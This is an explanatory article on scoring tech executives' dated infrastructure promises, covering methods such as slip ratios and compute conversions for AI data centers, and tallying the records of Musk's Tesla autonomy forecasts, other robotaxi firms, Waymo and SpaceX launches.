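# How accurate tech founders' public infrastructure forecasts have been

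## What counts as a dated promise, and how to score one

Founders and chief executives of technology companies often say in public how much they will build and by when. They have named years for driverless taxi fleets, rocket launches, battery plants, chip factories and, lately, AI data centers. A few of these projects were early, some were on time, many were years late, and some never happened. Most published counts of these promises concern Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

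A *dated promise* is a public statement that a stated thing, or a stated amount of it, will exist by a stated time. Such promises matter to people who forecast AI because progress in AI depends heavily on how much computing power exists. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that, on current trends, the largest training run in two years could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips need buildings and electricity, which are usually announced before the ground is cleared. Epoch AI tracks sites by satellite and through building permits, but its *Methodology* says it lists a planned site only once construction has started. In practice, this limits most of its view to two or three years ahead. Beyond that, forecasters mostly have executives' announcements to rely on.

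### Four kinds of statement

Press coverage tends to treat aspirations, internal targets that an executive states publicly, guidance to investors, and signed contracts as the same kind of promise. They differ in who loses something if the company misses the date.

An internal target is easily mistaken for a promise to investors. In Tesla's *Q1 2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), from May of that year, Musk tells analysts that Tesla was setting its staff and suppliers a date of 1 July 2017 to start making its cheaper car, the Model 3, and then calls it "an impossible date". The car had 6,000 or 7,000 unique parts, some would inevitably come late, and Tesla could not build a car with 1% of its parts missing. He argued that Tesla still had to hold people to July because otherwise volume production would not begin by late 2017. Suppliers who missed the date stood to lose Tesla's business,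 but Musk told investors not to expect Tesla to meet it, and he predicted that some articles would misread him. A JPMorgan analyst then asked what gave him confidence in a run rate of 200,000 to 400,000 Model 3s a year "approximately 14 months from now", which is July 2017, and Musk had to explain it again.

The late 2017 date was guidance, meaning a listed company's own forecast for its investors. Tesla (2016) gave it in that quarter's shareholder letter, along with a forecast of 80,000 to 90,000 deliveries for the year and a plan to build 500,000 cars in 2018 instead of 2020. Investors call a company's forecast of its capital spending *capex guidance*. On the same call, Tesla's finance chief said capital spending would probably run 50% above the $1.5 billion he had forecast a quarter earlier.

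A company that misses its guidance loses credibility with shareholders, but it risks less in court than one might expect. *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, covers a 2021 ruling on Musk's 2017 statements about making 5,000 cars a week. The court held that US law can protect even aspirational claims about the future if the company attaches meaningful warnings. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court did not consider that alone proof of intent to deceive.

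When another analyst asked where Tesla was heading by the end of the decade, Musk answered "maybe close to 1 million vehicles in 2020 or something like that". Anyone can check this forecast because it has a number and a year, but it is an aspiration because Musk did not commit to it.

It can be hard to tell whether an announced deal is a contract. On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a plan for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026, and an investment by Nvidia of up to $100 billion (OpenAI, 2025). The plan was based on a letter of intent, which records that two firms mean to reach a deal. More than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief told a conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's quarterly filing warned investors that there was "no assurance" of one (quoted in Wccftech).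 By early 2026 the $100 billion had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

In August 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement for a site in Pike County, Ohio. It secured "up to" roughly 8 gigawatts, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) gives an expected date of 2028 for the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of that total. Nvidia is guaranteeing as much as $105 billion, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, points out that the guarantee covers the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent. A contract settles who pays if things go wrong, but it may leave the opening date nearly as vague as a press release would.

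### The measures

Five quantities do most of the work in scoring a promise.

- The *announced lead* is the time between the day somebody makes the promise and the date it names.
- The *slip* is the number of months between the promised date and the actual one.
- The *slip ratio* is the actual lead divided by the announced lead, so 1 is on time and 2 means the thing took twice as long.
- The *delivered fraction* is the amount in place on the promised date divided by the amount promised.
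- The *on-time rate* is the share of a set of promises that somebody kept by their dates.

Suppose a company called Marlow makes four promises on 1 January 2015, and a scorer checks them ten years later. One is to build a 500-megawatt data center within a year. After a year, 200 megawatts are running, and the rest takes until July 2017.

| Marlow's promise | Promised date | Actual date | Announced lead | Slip | Slip ratio | Delivered fraction |
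|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Jan 2016 | Jul 2017 | 12 months | 18 months | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Chip factory | Jan 2021 | Jan 2024 | 72 months | 36 months | 1.5 | 0 |
| Depot | Jan 2017 | Nov 2016 | 24 months | −2 months | 0.92 | 1 |
| Battery plant | Jan 2019 | none by Jan 2025 | 48 months | over 72 months | over 2.5 | 0 |

The data center had a much worse slip ratio than the chip factory, but its slip was half as long. A customer waiting for chips cares about the 36-month slip, while someone deciding how much time to add to Marlow's next announced timeline cares more about the ratio. New Space Economy (2026), a website that scored SpaceX's milestones from 2002 onward, publishes both figures for this reason.

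When the announced lead is short, the slip ratio is sensitive to how the scorer reads a vague date. If an executive says in January that a product will arrive "this year", a scorer who takes the middle of the year counts a lead of six months, and one who takes the end counts twelve. If the product arrives the following March, the first scorer gets a slip ratio of 2.3 and the second gets 1.2. New Space Economy converts loose phrases such as "2 to 3 years" to midpoints and flags them. Using the last day of the window instead favors the executive.

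100% is probably the wrong standard for judging an on-time rate. *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, by Greenberg and M., quotes a 2024 post in which Musk said he generally aims for the 50th-percentile date, so half his predictions should be late and half early. An executive who achieved this would be an excellent forecaster, with an on-time rate of 50% and a median slip ratio of about 1. Most executives attach no probability to their dates, and a reader of the press release will usually assume one well above 50%.

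### Three ways to get the score wrong

Vague goals are the most common problem. Greenberg and M. counted a prediction only if it had an explicit or clearly implied deadline that had already passed. Without a deadline, they argue, a prediction can never be false, only true or not yet true. They also excluded anything Musk could bring about at will, such as a company announcement on a given day. Their filter removed only a handful of statements, but other counts have lost far more. In NDTV's account of a New York Times tally of 602 Musk goals, about a third were too vague to check or had no public update. Counting such goals as misses penalizes an executive for things that may have happened, while dropping them makes an executive who is precise only when sure look very punctual. An on-time rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the total includes vague promises and promises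 not yet due.

On a 2016 call, Tesla gave official guidance of "volume production" in late 2017, which can't be scored without first deciding how many cars count as volume. Musk's self-described rough guess of 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3s in the second half of 2017 is easy to score.

Some goals change meaning after a company announces them. Large data centers open in stages, and Epoch AI notes that companies do not always specify those stages. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would be running in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027. If Microsoft had promised only to "open" Fairwater by a date between the two, it could have claimed success on the first phase while a critic called the promise a failure. The remedy is to fix the goal's meaning on the day of the promise. New Space Economy treats "orbital flight" and "orbital flight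 with booster recovery" as separate milestones. When a company redefines a goal, New Space Economy records a new event and keeps the original date.

The last mistake is to study only finished projects. Marlow finished three, with a median slip ratio of 1.5. The battery plant is an *overdue promise*, meaning that its date has passed with nothing delivered. Its final slip is unknown but must exceed the time already elapsed. Statisticians call such a value censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. Leaving out the plant makes Marlow's record look better than it is. Including it at its minimum slip ratio of 2.5 raises the median to 2.0, which won't change however late the plant turns out to be. It also lowers the on-time rate from one in three to one in four.

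Abandoned goals are even harder to score than overdue ones because they have no finite delay. New Space Economy lists them but excludes them, along with overdue goals, from its main multipliers, which are based on ten finished milestones. Those multipliers estimate when a SpaceX project will arrive if it does arrive. The chance that it will arrive needs a separate estimate.

### A gigawatt of what?

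A promise can also be ambiguous because the company didn't say what its number measures. Companies announce data centers in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, which can be measured in several ways. *IT power* is what the computing equipment can draw. *Facility power* adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Epoch AI currently uses a default ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. In one recent count, Epoch AI put 96 sites at 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, so two correct figures for the same sites can differ by almost a third.

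Epoch AI estimates that, for recent Nvidia systems, a server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, all the IT equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility at its peak needs 1.4 times the IT power. That works out to 2.44 watts at the site for each watt in a chip, so a 1 GW facility has about 710 MW of IT power and about 410 MW of chips. These figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, so a company's electricity use is not a good check on what it has built.

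Promises stated in dollars have the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. A $100 billion budget therefore buys the same buildings whether they are counted as 2.6 GW of IT power or 3.3 GW of facility power.

For AI forecasting the quantity that matters is computation, and since chips differ, analysts convert them to *H100-equivalents*: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, the low-precision arithmetic that it believes most of the largest training runs use. It also halves Nvidia's published speed, because Nvidia normally quotes a figure "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the number and does not apply to most work. One H100 then performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and

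H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

A hypothetical chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 5 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second is worth about 2.5 H100s. If "1 GW" means IT power, dividing by 1,000 watts and by the overheads for servers and other IT equipment (1.53 × 1.14, or about 1.74) gives roughly 575,000 chips, or 1.45 million H100-equivalents. If it means facility power, and the facility draws 1.4 times as much power as its IT equipment, the total is about 1.04 million H100-equivalents. A forecaster who mistakes facility power for IT power therefore overestimates computing capacity by 40%, apart from any error about whether the company will be late.

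Chip counts are no more reliable. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so an announcement of 50,000 chips could mean 50,000 or 100,000 processors.

The delivered amount is also uncertain, since outsiders usually have to estimate it. For OpenAI and Oracle's data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources that put facility power at between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. In general, it expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate for a site is 0.8 times the promised capacity, the company may well have delivered all of it.

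## Driverless cars, 2013 to 2026

Elon Musk has been predicting dates for self-driving Teslas since 2013, and was still doing so in October 2026. It is easy to check whether he met those dates but harder to tell what he promised, because people use "self-driving" to mean two things. In a *supervised* system, the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road, ready to take over. In an *unsupervised* system, nobody has to watch, so the car can drive empty or carry a sleeping passenger. Tesla sells a supervised system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), but Musk's promises have nearly always been about the unsupervised kind.

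### Four promises by Musk

In September 2013 Musk said Tesla "should be able to do 90 percent of miles driven" autonomously within three years. Tesla released Autopilot, which steered the car on highways, in October 2015, but drivers had to keep watching it. If supervised driving counts, the forecast has probably come true by now for some owners. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese report on Tesla's results (苏 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). If "autonomously" means that nobody has to watch, no customer's Tesla can drive any of its miles that way, and the slip ratio is already above 4.4.

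In October 2016 Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch, including the charger". He repeated the date in April 2017. In February 2018 he thought the drive was three months away, or six at most. Tesla never made the drive. At the end of December 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported that his car had driven him from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without him ever taking over. He sat at the wheel supervising and had to plug in the charger himself. Even if that counts, it took nearly eight times as long as Musk forecast in October 2016.

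The most famous promise dates from April 2019, when Musk told investors that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Tesla had none of these driverless taxis at the end of 2020. In January 2026 it began running a few in Austin, Texas, with no employee aboard. That gives a slip ratio of about 4 for the first robotaxi, and the ratio for a million will be higher.

Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis by 2020 depended on counting customers' cars, which Tesla would convert with a software update. Tesla fitted its cars with a computer called Hardware 3 from early 2019 until early 2023. In April 2026 Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving because it has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability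 to Self-Drive* (2026) puts the number of affected cars in the millions. Most of the cars behind the 2019 promise therefore could not have become robotaxis at any date without a new computer and new cameras.

In July 2025, a month after Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Musk said its autonomous taxis would probably be available to "about half the population of the US" by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026) compares that forecast with the service in June 2026. By October 2025, Longport reported, Musk had cut the goal to 8 to 10 cities, with no safety drivers in parts of Austin. At the end of the year, Tesla was carrying passengers in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car. About 10 million people live in those two regions. Even if all of them count as served, Tesla delivered about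 6% of the July forecast, and 0% if "autonomous" excludes cars with an employee on board.

### The full tally

Between September 2013 and January 2026, Musk made at least 37 public statements that gave a date for a Tesla autonomy milestone. Three have deadlines at the end of December 2026. The table sorts the other 34 by the time between the statement and the end of the window he named.

| Announced lead | Met | Partly met | Missed | Total |
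|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months or less | 2 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| More than six months | 1 | 1 | 21 | 23 |
| All | 3 | 3 | 28 | 34 |

The on-time rate is 9%, or 18% if a partly met promise counts as kept. Both figures exclude the three promises not yet due.

The three correct forecasts are modest and cover only two events. In June 2025 Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on June 28, and one did, over about 15 miles of Austin roads. In January 2026 he said production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. The April start also fulfilled an October 2024 forecast that Tesla would be producing the Cybercab in 2026.

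Tesla partly met three more of Musk's forecasts by delivering something narrower than he had described. In October 2014 he said a Tesla would be able to handle 90% of a driver's miles the next year. Autopilot arrived in time, but only for highways. In August 2022 he hoped to have self-driving in wide release by the end of the year, and that November Tesla gave every North American buyer of FSD a supervised test version. In January 2025 he promised "unsupervised" paid rides in Austin in June. The rides began on 22 June with a *safety monitor*, a Tesla employee who sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car.

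Short lead times seem to help Musk keep his promises, since Tesla at least partly kept 4 of the 11 promises with short leads and 2 of the 23 with longer ones. But Tesla also missed short deadlines. In 2018 Musk gave the coast-to-coast drive six months at most, and in July 2020 he gave Tesla until the end of that year to have the basics of a car that could drive itself anywhere. Tesla's control over the whole task explains more than lead time does. Tesla could choose when to start a production line and which route to use for a single delivery, but it could not decide when its software would be safe enough to run unwatched, and it kept its Austin date by adding a person to watch the software.

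The 28 misses are also far from independent. Musk repeatedly made much the same forecast, that full autonomy was a year or two away. Most of the 37 statements concern five projects: hands-off highway driving, the coast-to-coast trip, unsupervised driving in customers' cars, a driverless taxi service, and the Cybercab. Only the Cybercab started on time. One project in five is still a poor record, but counting statements makes it look worse because each missed forecast for the same project is counted separately.

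### Tesla's service in December 2026

Tesla now carries paying passengers without an employee aboard in five metropolitan areas in Texas (Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio) and three in Florida (Miami, Orlando and Tampa). Its Bay Area cars all still have safety drivers.

Removing the safety monitors from Tesla's robotaxis took much longer than Musk expected. In September 2025 he said there should be no safety driver by the end of the year. Tesla removed them from a few Austin cars in January 2026, only weeks late, but the Austin fleet as a whole did not appear to be running without them until August, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

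Expansion has also been late, though by less. In January 2026 Tesla planned to add Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas in the first half of the year. By 30 June it had opened two of the seven, Dallas and Houston. The three Florida cities followed within three weeks, but Phoenix and Las Vegas have still not opened. In July BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) described a more cautious company that had reached only a handful of new cities in a year.

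Tesla's robotaxi fleet started with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025 and now has more than 1,300, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Kothari took the figure from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that compiles public and crowd-sourced data. Texas alone had authorized 1,958 Tesla robotaxis by 4 December, but some of them may not be carrying passengers. Some areas have very few cars, such as Houston, where Tesla had 34 for its newly enlarged zone in late October (Lambert, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, 2026). In June, Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) described a service that riders could not yet rely on.

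Unsupervised mileage has risen even faster. Tesla reached a total of 1 million miles on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and more than 3.3 million by 21 October. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not tell whether that total included supervised miles. If it did not, Tesla would have had to average about 1.1 million miles a week for six weeks, twice its best week in October. This is possible because its mileage was growing by more than 10% a week, but 3.3 million is the safer figure.

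Cybercab output is hard to determine. Tesla reports that its Texas factory has the capacity to build more than 125,000 a year. In the third quarter Tesla built 464,391 vehicles, of which 457,387 were Model 3s and Model Ys. The other 7,004 include Cybertruck pickups, so if the total also includes Cybercabs, Tesla made fewer than 7,004 of them, compared with over 31,000 at full capacity. Texas had 45 registered Cybercabs on 3 September, the day Tesla introduced the car to its Austin service, and 1,224 on 4 December. In October 2024 Musk forecast "volume production" in 2026, a phrase as hard to score here as it was for the Model 3.

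The three promises due this month all look likely to fail.

- In January 2026 Musk said Tesla expected to have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year, pending approval by regulators, and to be in dozens of major cities. About 34 million people live in the eight areas, a tenth of the country, and Tesla serves only parts of each. On the most generous reading the delivered fraction is between 0.2 and 0.4. Eight areas are not dozens, and the two states are also well short of the "dozen or so" that Musk hoped for in April.
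- In April 2025 he predicted millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. Tesla has one or two thousand.
- In July 2025 he said owners would be able to add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026. "I'm not sure when next year, but confidently next year," Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying. In October 2026 Tesla said it would happen next year.

That last promise depends on unsupervised driving in customers' cars, which slipped again in 2026. In April Musk guessed it would arrive "probably in the fourth quarter", one region at a time. He added that a large-scale release made little sense with major improvements coming in version 15 of the software. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026) objected that improvements are always coming, so by that standard the release would never happen. This seems a little unfair, as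 Musk had named a specific version and expected it by early 2027 at the latest. But on the October call Tesla moved customer cars to 2027, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. The company also said that Cybercabs might reach private buyers by the end of 2026, though Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the buyers would have no way to use them.

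One of Musk's longer-range forecasts has held up fairly well. According to Fortune, he said in April 2025 that Tesla would start its robotaxi service in June with 10 to 20 cars, and that by the second half of 2026 the service would be in multiple US cities and contributing meaningfully to Tesla's results. He was right about the cars and the cities, but he conceded a year later that robotaxi revenue would probably not be "super material" in 2026.

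### Google, Lyft, Uber, Ford and GM

Like Musk, several companies in the 2010s announced driverless cars for dates that have long passed, and most gave up.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin made one of the first forecasts in September 2012, when California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on self-driving cars. Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people would experience them, which puts the deadline at September 2017. Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, began giving rides to selected members of the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in April 2017, with a trained driver at the wheel. Brin was on time if "experience" means sitting in a car that steers itself. If it means a ride that anyone can order with nobody in the front seat, the date is October 2020 and the slip ratio is 1.6, the best result among the early promises.

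Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote in September 2016 that autonomous vehicles would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. He also expected private car ownership to all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2021 human drivers still gave nearly all of Lyft's rides, and the company sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary.

In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a high volume of fully autonomous cars, with no steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing in 2021. In December 2021, the Ford-backed start-up Argo AI put a few cars on Lyft's network in Miami with safety drivers inside. Ford had just about met its date, but with a much more limited service than it had promised. Argo closed in October 2022, so Ford's promise counts as abandoned and has no slip ratio.

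General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it expected to launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. If that small late-night service counted as "at scale", GM would have taken twice as long as it had forecast. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

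Uber agreed in November 2017 to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for a self-driving fleet between 2019 and 2021. Two months later its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that Uber would have autonomous cars in real service within about 18 months. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in December 2020 Uber sold the division without having delivered the technology it was building. Uber customers got driverless rides in October 2023, in Waymo cars in Phoenix, which gives a slip ratio of 3.8 for passengers.

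| Promise | Made | Due | What arrived | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: rides for ordinary people | Sep 2012 | Sep 2017 | Driverless rides for the public, Oct 2020 | 1.6 |
| Ford: high-volume driverless ride-hailing | Aug 2016 | end 2021 | A few cars with safety drivers | abandoned |
| Lyft: most rides autonomous | Sep 2016 | Sep 2021 | Almost none | over 2 |
| GM: robotaxis at scale | Nov 2017 | end 2019 | Small service, Feb 2022, later closed | 2 at best |
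| Uber: autonomous cars in service | Jan 2018 | mid-2019 | Waymo's cars on Uber's app, Oct 2023 | 3.8 |
| Tesla: over a million robotaxis | Apr 2019 | end 2020 | First few in Jan 2026, 1,300 or more now | over 4.6 |

No one in this table met their forecast date, so Musk's personality cannot explain all of his misses. Engineers across the industry underestimated the same problem. Musk differs mainly because he kept renewing the promise after 2020, when most of the others had stopped, and because Tesla eventually put driverless cars on the road.

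### Waymo

Waymo is the most successful company in the field, but it has also missed some very large targets. In March 2018 it said Jaguar would build up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars for it in the first two years of production, enough for a potential million trips a day. That May it agreed to take up to 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler. Because both figures were upper limits, almost any outcome would be consistent with the announcements, but as forecasts they were far too high. More than eight years later Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles of all types and provides 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day.

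Waymo also once met a launch date with a person still supervising in the car, as Tesla later did in Austin. It said it would open a driverless ride service to the public around Phoenix in 2018, and it launched Waymo One that December with trained drivers behind the wheel. The general public there could not order a car without a driver for another 22 months.

Waymo's recent, smaller promises have gone better. In December 2024 it said it would open to riders in Miami in 2026, and it did so in January 2026. In May 2025 it had 1,500 cars on the road and planned to add 2,000 more Jaguars through 2026. By October 2026 the fleet had passed the implied total of 3,500, although some of the added vehicles are a newer van model. In September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major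 US cities*).

Waymo drives far more driverless miles than Tesla overall, but not everywhere. In late October Musk said the race "was never a real contest" after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, against a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Waymo's figure was an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Across all cities, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that quarter, while Tesla's best week was 558,000. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June.

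In October 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would be giving a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. A year later, Waymo reported more than 500,000. Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that California, the company's largest market, supplied roughly 357,000 rides a week in September, a record for the state. Nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drove there were without a passenger. Waymo would have to nearly double its weekly rides in under three months to reach its target, so it seems likely to deliver between 50% and 70% of the rides it forecast.

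Waymo plans to expand its fleet even more steeply, to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, five times its present number. It will pay for some of them with $5 billion of new debt, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Both figures come from people familiar with the plans, so they are closer to internal targets than to promises. If Waymo reaches 20,000 in 2027, it will have matched the size of its Jaguar order about five years late.

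## Rocket launches and new rockets

Each year SpaceX, the rocket company Musk founded in 2002, forecasts how often it will launch the Falcon 9, which has flown since June 2010. Another Falcon 9 launch is close to a *repeat build*, a job the company has done many times. SpaceX also gives dates for vehicles it has not finished designing. A new rocket is a *first-of-a-kind project*, which needs a product or process nobody has yet made work.

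### Falcon launches per year

The table compares SpaceX's launch target for each year with the number of launches it made. Most targets date from around the start of the year, but for 2025 and 2026 the table uses the targets in force by mid-year. The totals include the Falcon Heavy, which is essentially three Falcon 9 boosters joined together. Where SpaceX gave a range, the delivered fraction is based on the midpoint.

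| Year | Target | Launches | Delivered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 2017 | 20–24 | 18 | 0.82 |
| 2018 | about 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 24–25 | 13 | 0.53 |
| 2020 | 35–38 | 26 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | 48 | 31 | 0.65 |
| 2022 | 52 | 61 | 1.17 |
| 2023 | up to 100 | 96 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | 144 | 134 | 0.93 |
| 2025 | 170 | 165 | 0.97 |
| 2026 | 140–145 | 126 by 4 December | 0.88 so far |

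SpaceX hit its launch target in only one of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, an on-time rate of 10%. But the share of forecast launches it flew rose from about 65% in 2016–2021 to 98% in 2022–2025, an improvement the on-time rate doesn't show.

The early misses had several causes. In March 2016 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that 18 launches that year would not be a stretch (SpaceNews, 2016). On 1 September a Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad, and the company did not fly again that year. But it had launched only eight times in the first eight months, a pace of 12 a year, so it would probably have missed the target even without the explosion.

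SpaceX had expected 24 or 25 launches in 2019, according to SpaceNews (2019), and had flown 10 by September, when Shotwell forecast seven or eight more before the end of the year. It flew three. The rockets were ready but the customers' satellites were not, so the forecast was wrong even though it covered less than four months and a rocket that already worked.

SpaceX had meanwhile begun launching its own satellites for Starlink, its internet service. Shotwell told reporters that she expected a record 2020 because of Starlink (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX poised to accelerate launch cadence with series of Starlink missions*, 2019), though she also said the factory needed to build second stages faster. The company set records in 2020 and 2021 but missed its targets in both years. Musk had warned that 48 launches in 2021 would take "a lot of improvements" (Space Explored, *Elon Musk teases SpaceX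 goal to double rocket launches in 2021*, 2020). In March 2022 he raised that year's target from 52 launches to 60 (Space Explored, *SpaceX aiming for consecutive record-setting years with new launch goals*, 2022), and SpaceX beat both. By then it was reusing boosters routinely and could fill gaps in its schedule with its own satellites.

In 2016 Shotwell expected 24 launches in 2017 and growth of 30% to 50% a year after that. Her forecast looks much better now than it did at the time. Fortune (2016) calculated that even the lower rate meant a launch every week by 2020, a pace SpaceX did not reach until 2022. But its launches grew from 18 in 2017 to 165 in 2025, or about 32% a year. Growth of 30% a year from 24 launches would have given 196 in 2025, only about 19% more than the actual number.

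SpaceX planned for fewer launches in 2026. Shotwell told TIME to expect "maybe 140, 145-ish" (OKDIARIO, *SpaceX is starting to move on from Falcon 9*, 2026). The Falcon 9 made its 126th flight of the year on 4 December (Wall, *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*, 2026). At its average pace for the year, it will finish with about 136 flights.

The decline follows from SpaceX moving Starlink to Starship, its much larger new rocket. *A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026) notes that November was the first month in four years without a Falcon 9 Starlink launch. One Starship flight on 13 November carried 26 satellites that add as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 Starlink launches, according to SpaceX figures in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026). The number of launches will therefore soon be a poor measure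 of how much capacity SpaceX is putting into space.

### First flights of new vehicles

New Space Economy's dataset, published in June 2026, is the best public record of SpaceX's new vehicles. Seven of its ten finished milestones are first-of-a-kind flight hardware. The other three are the first reuse of a Falcon 9 booster, a chatbot release, and xAI's Colossus data center, the only one to arrive early. The table lists the seven hardware milestones, with one correction.

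| Milestone | Promise made | Due | Achieved | Slip (months) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1: first launch | Jan 2004 | mid-2004 | Mar 2006 | 21 | 4.5 |
| Falcon 9: first launch | Oct 2005 | first half of 2007 | Jun 2010 | 38 | 3.2 |
| Dragon: first cargo trip to the space station | Aug 2006 | Sep 2009 | May 2012 | 32 | 1.9 |
| Falcon Heavy: first launch | Apr 2011 | 2013 | Feb 2018 | 55 | 3.1 |
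| Crew Dragon: first astronauts | Sep 2014 | 2017 | May 2020 | 35 | 2.0 |
| Starship: first launch of the full rocket | early 2020 | summer 2021 | Apr 2023 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Starship: launch tower catches the booster | 2021 | 2022 | Oct 2024 | 33 | 3.8 |

New Space Economy reports a median slip ratio of 3.09 and a median slip of about 35 months. It lists a slip of 41 months and a ratio of 2.4 for Dragon, but its own dates for Dragon are only 32 months apart. Correcting this lowers the median slip to 33 months and leaves the median ratio unchanged.

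The Starship row is a bigger problem. New Space Economy calls the April 2023 launch the "first orbital flight", but that rocket blew up about four minutes after liftoff. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to Dinner. Using that date gives a slip of 61 months and a ratio of 4.4. This scoring is slightly harsh on SpaceX, which from 2024 was flying Starship almost fast enough to stay in orbit and deliberately kept it just short.

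Musk had also given an earlier date for reaching orbit than summer 2021. On 28 September 2019, in front of a prototype in Texas, he said SpaceX would try to get there in less than six months. It took exactly seven years, a slip ratio of 14. According to SpaceNews, he also said the prototype would fly to 20 kilometers in "about one or two months", but it burst in a pressure test that November.

None of this changes the medians much. With Starship's orbit dated to 2026, the median ratio is 3.2 and the median delay is 35 months, whichever of Musk's two promises is used. The individual rows are much less reliable than the medians, since a scorer can often choose between several starting dates. New Market Pitch's *SpaceX Milestone Tracker (2026)* (2026) lists the booster catch as 6 to 12 months late, while New Space Economy lists it as 33 months late. For Crew Dragon, New Space Economy counts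 from NASA's 2014 contract, but Musk had told the Wall Street Journal in April 2011 that SpaceX would probably put a person in space in about three years. Counting from that promise gives a ratio of 3.0 instead of 2.0.

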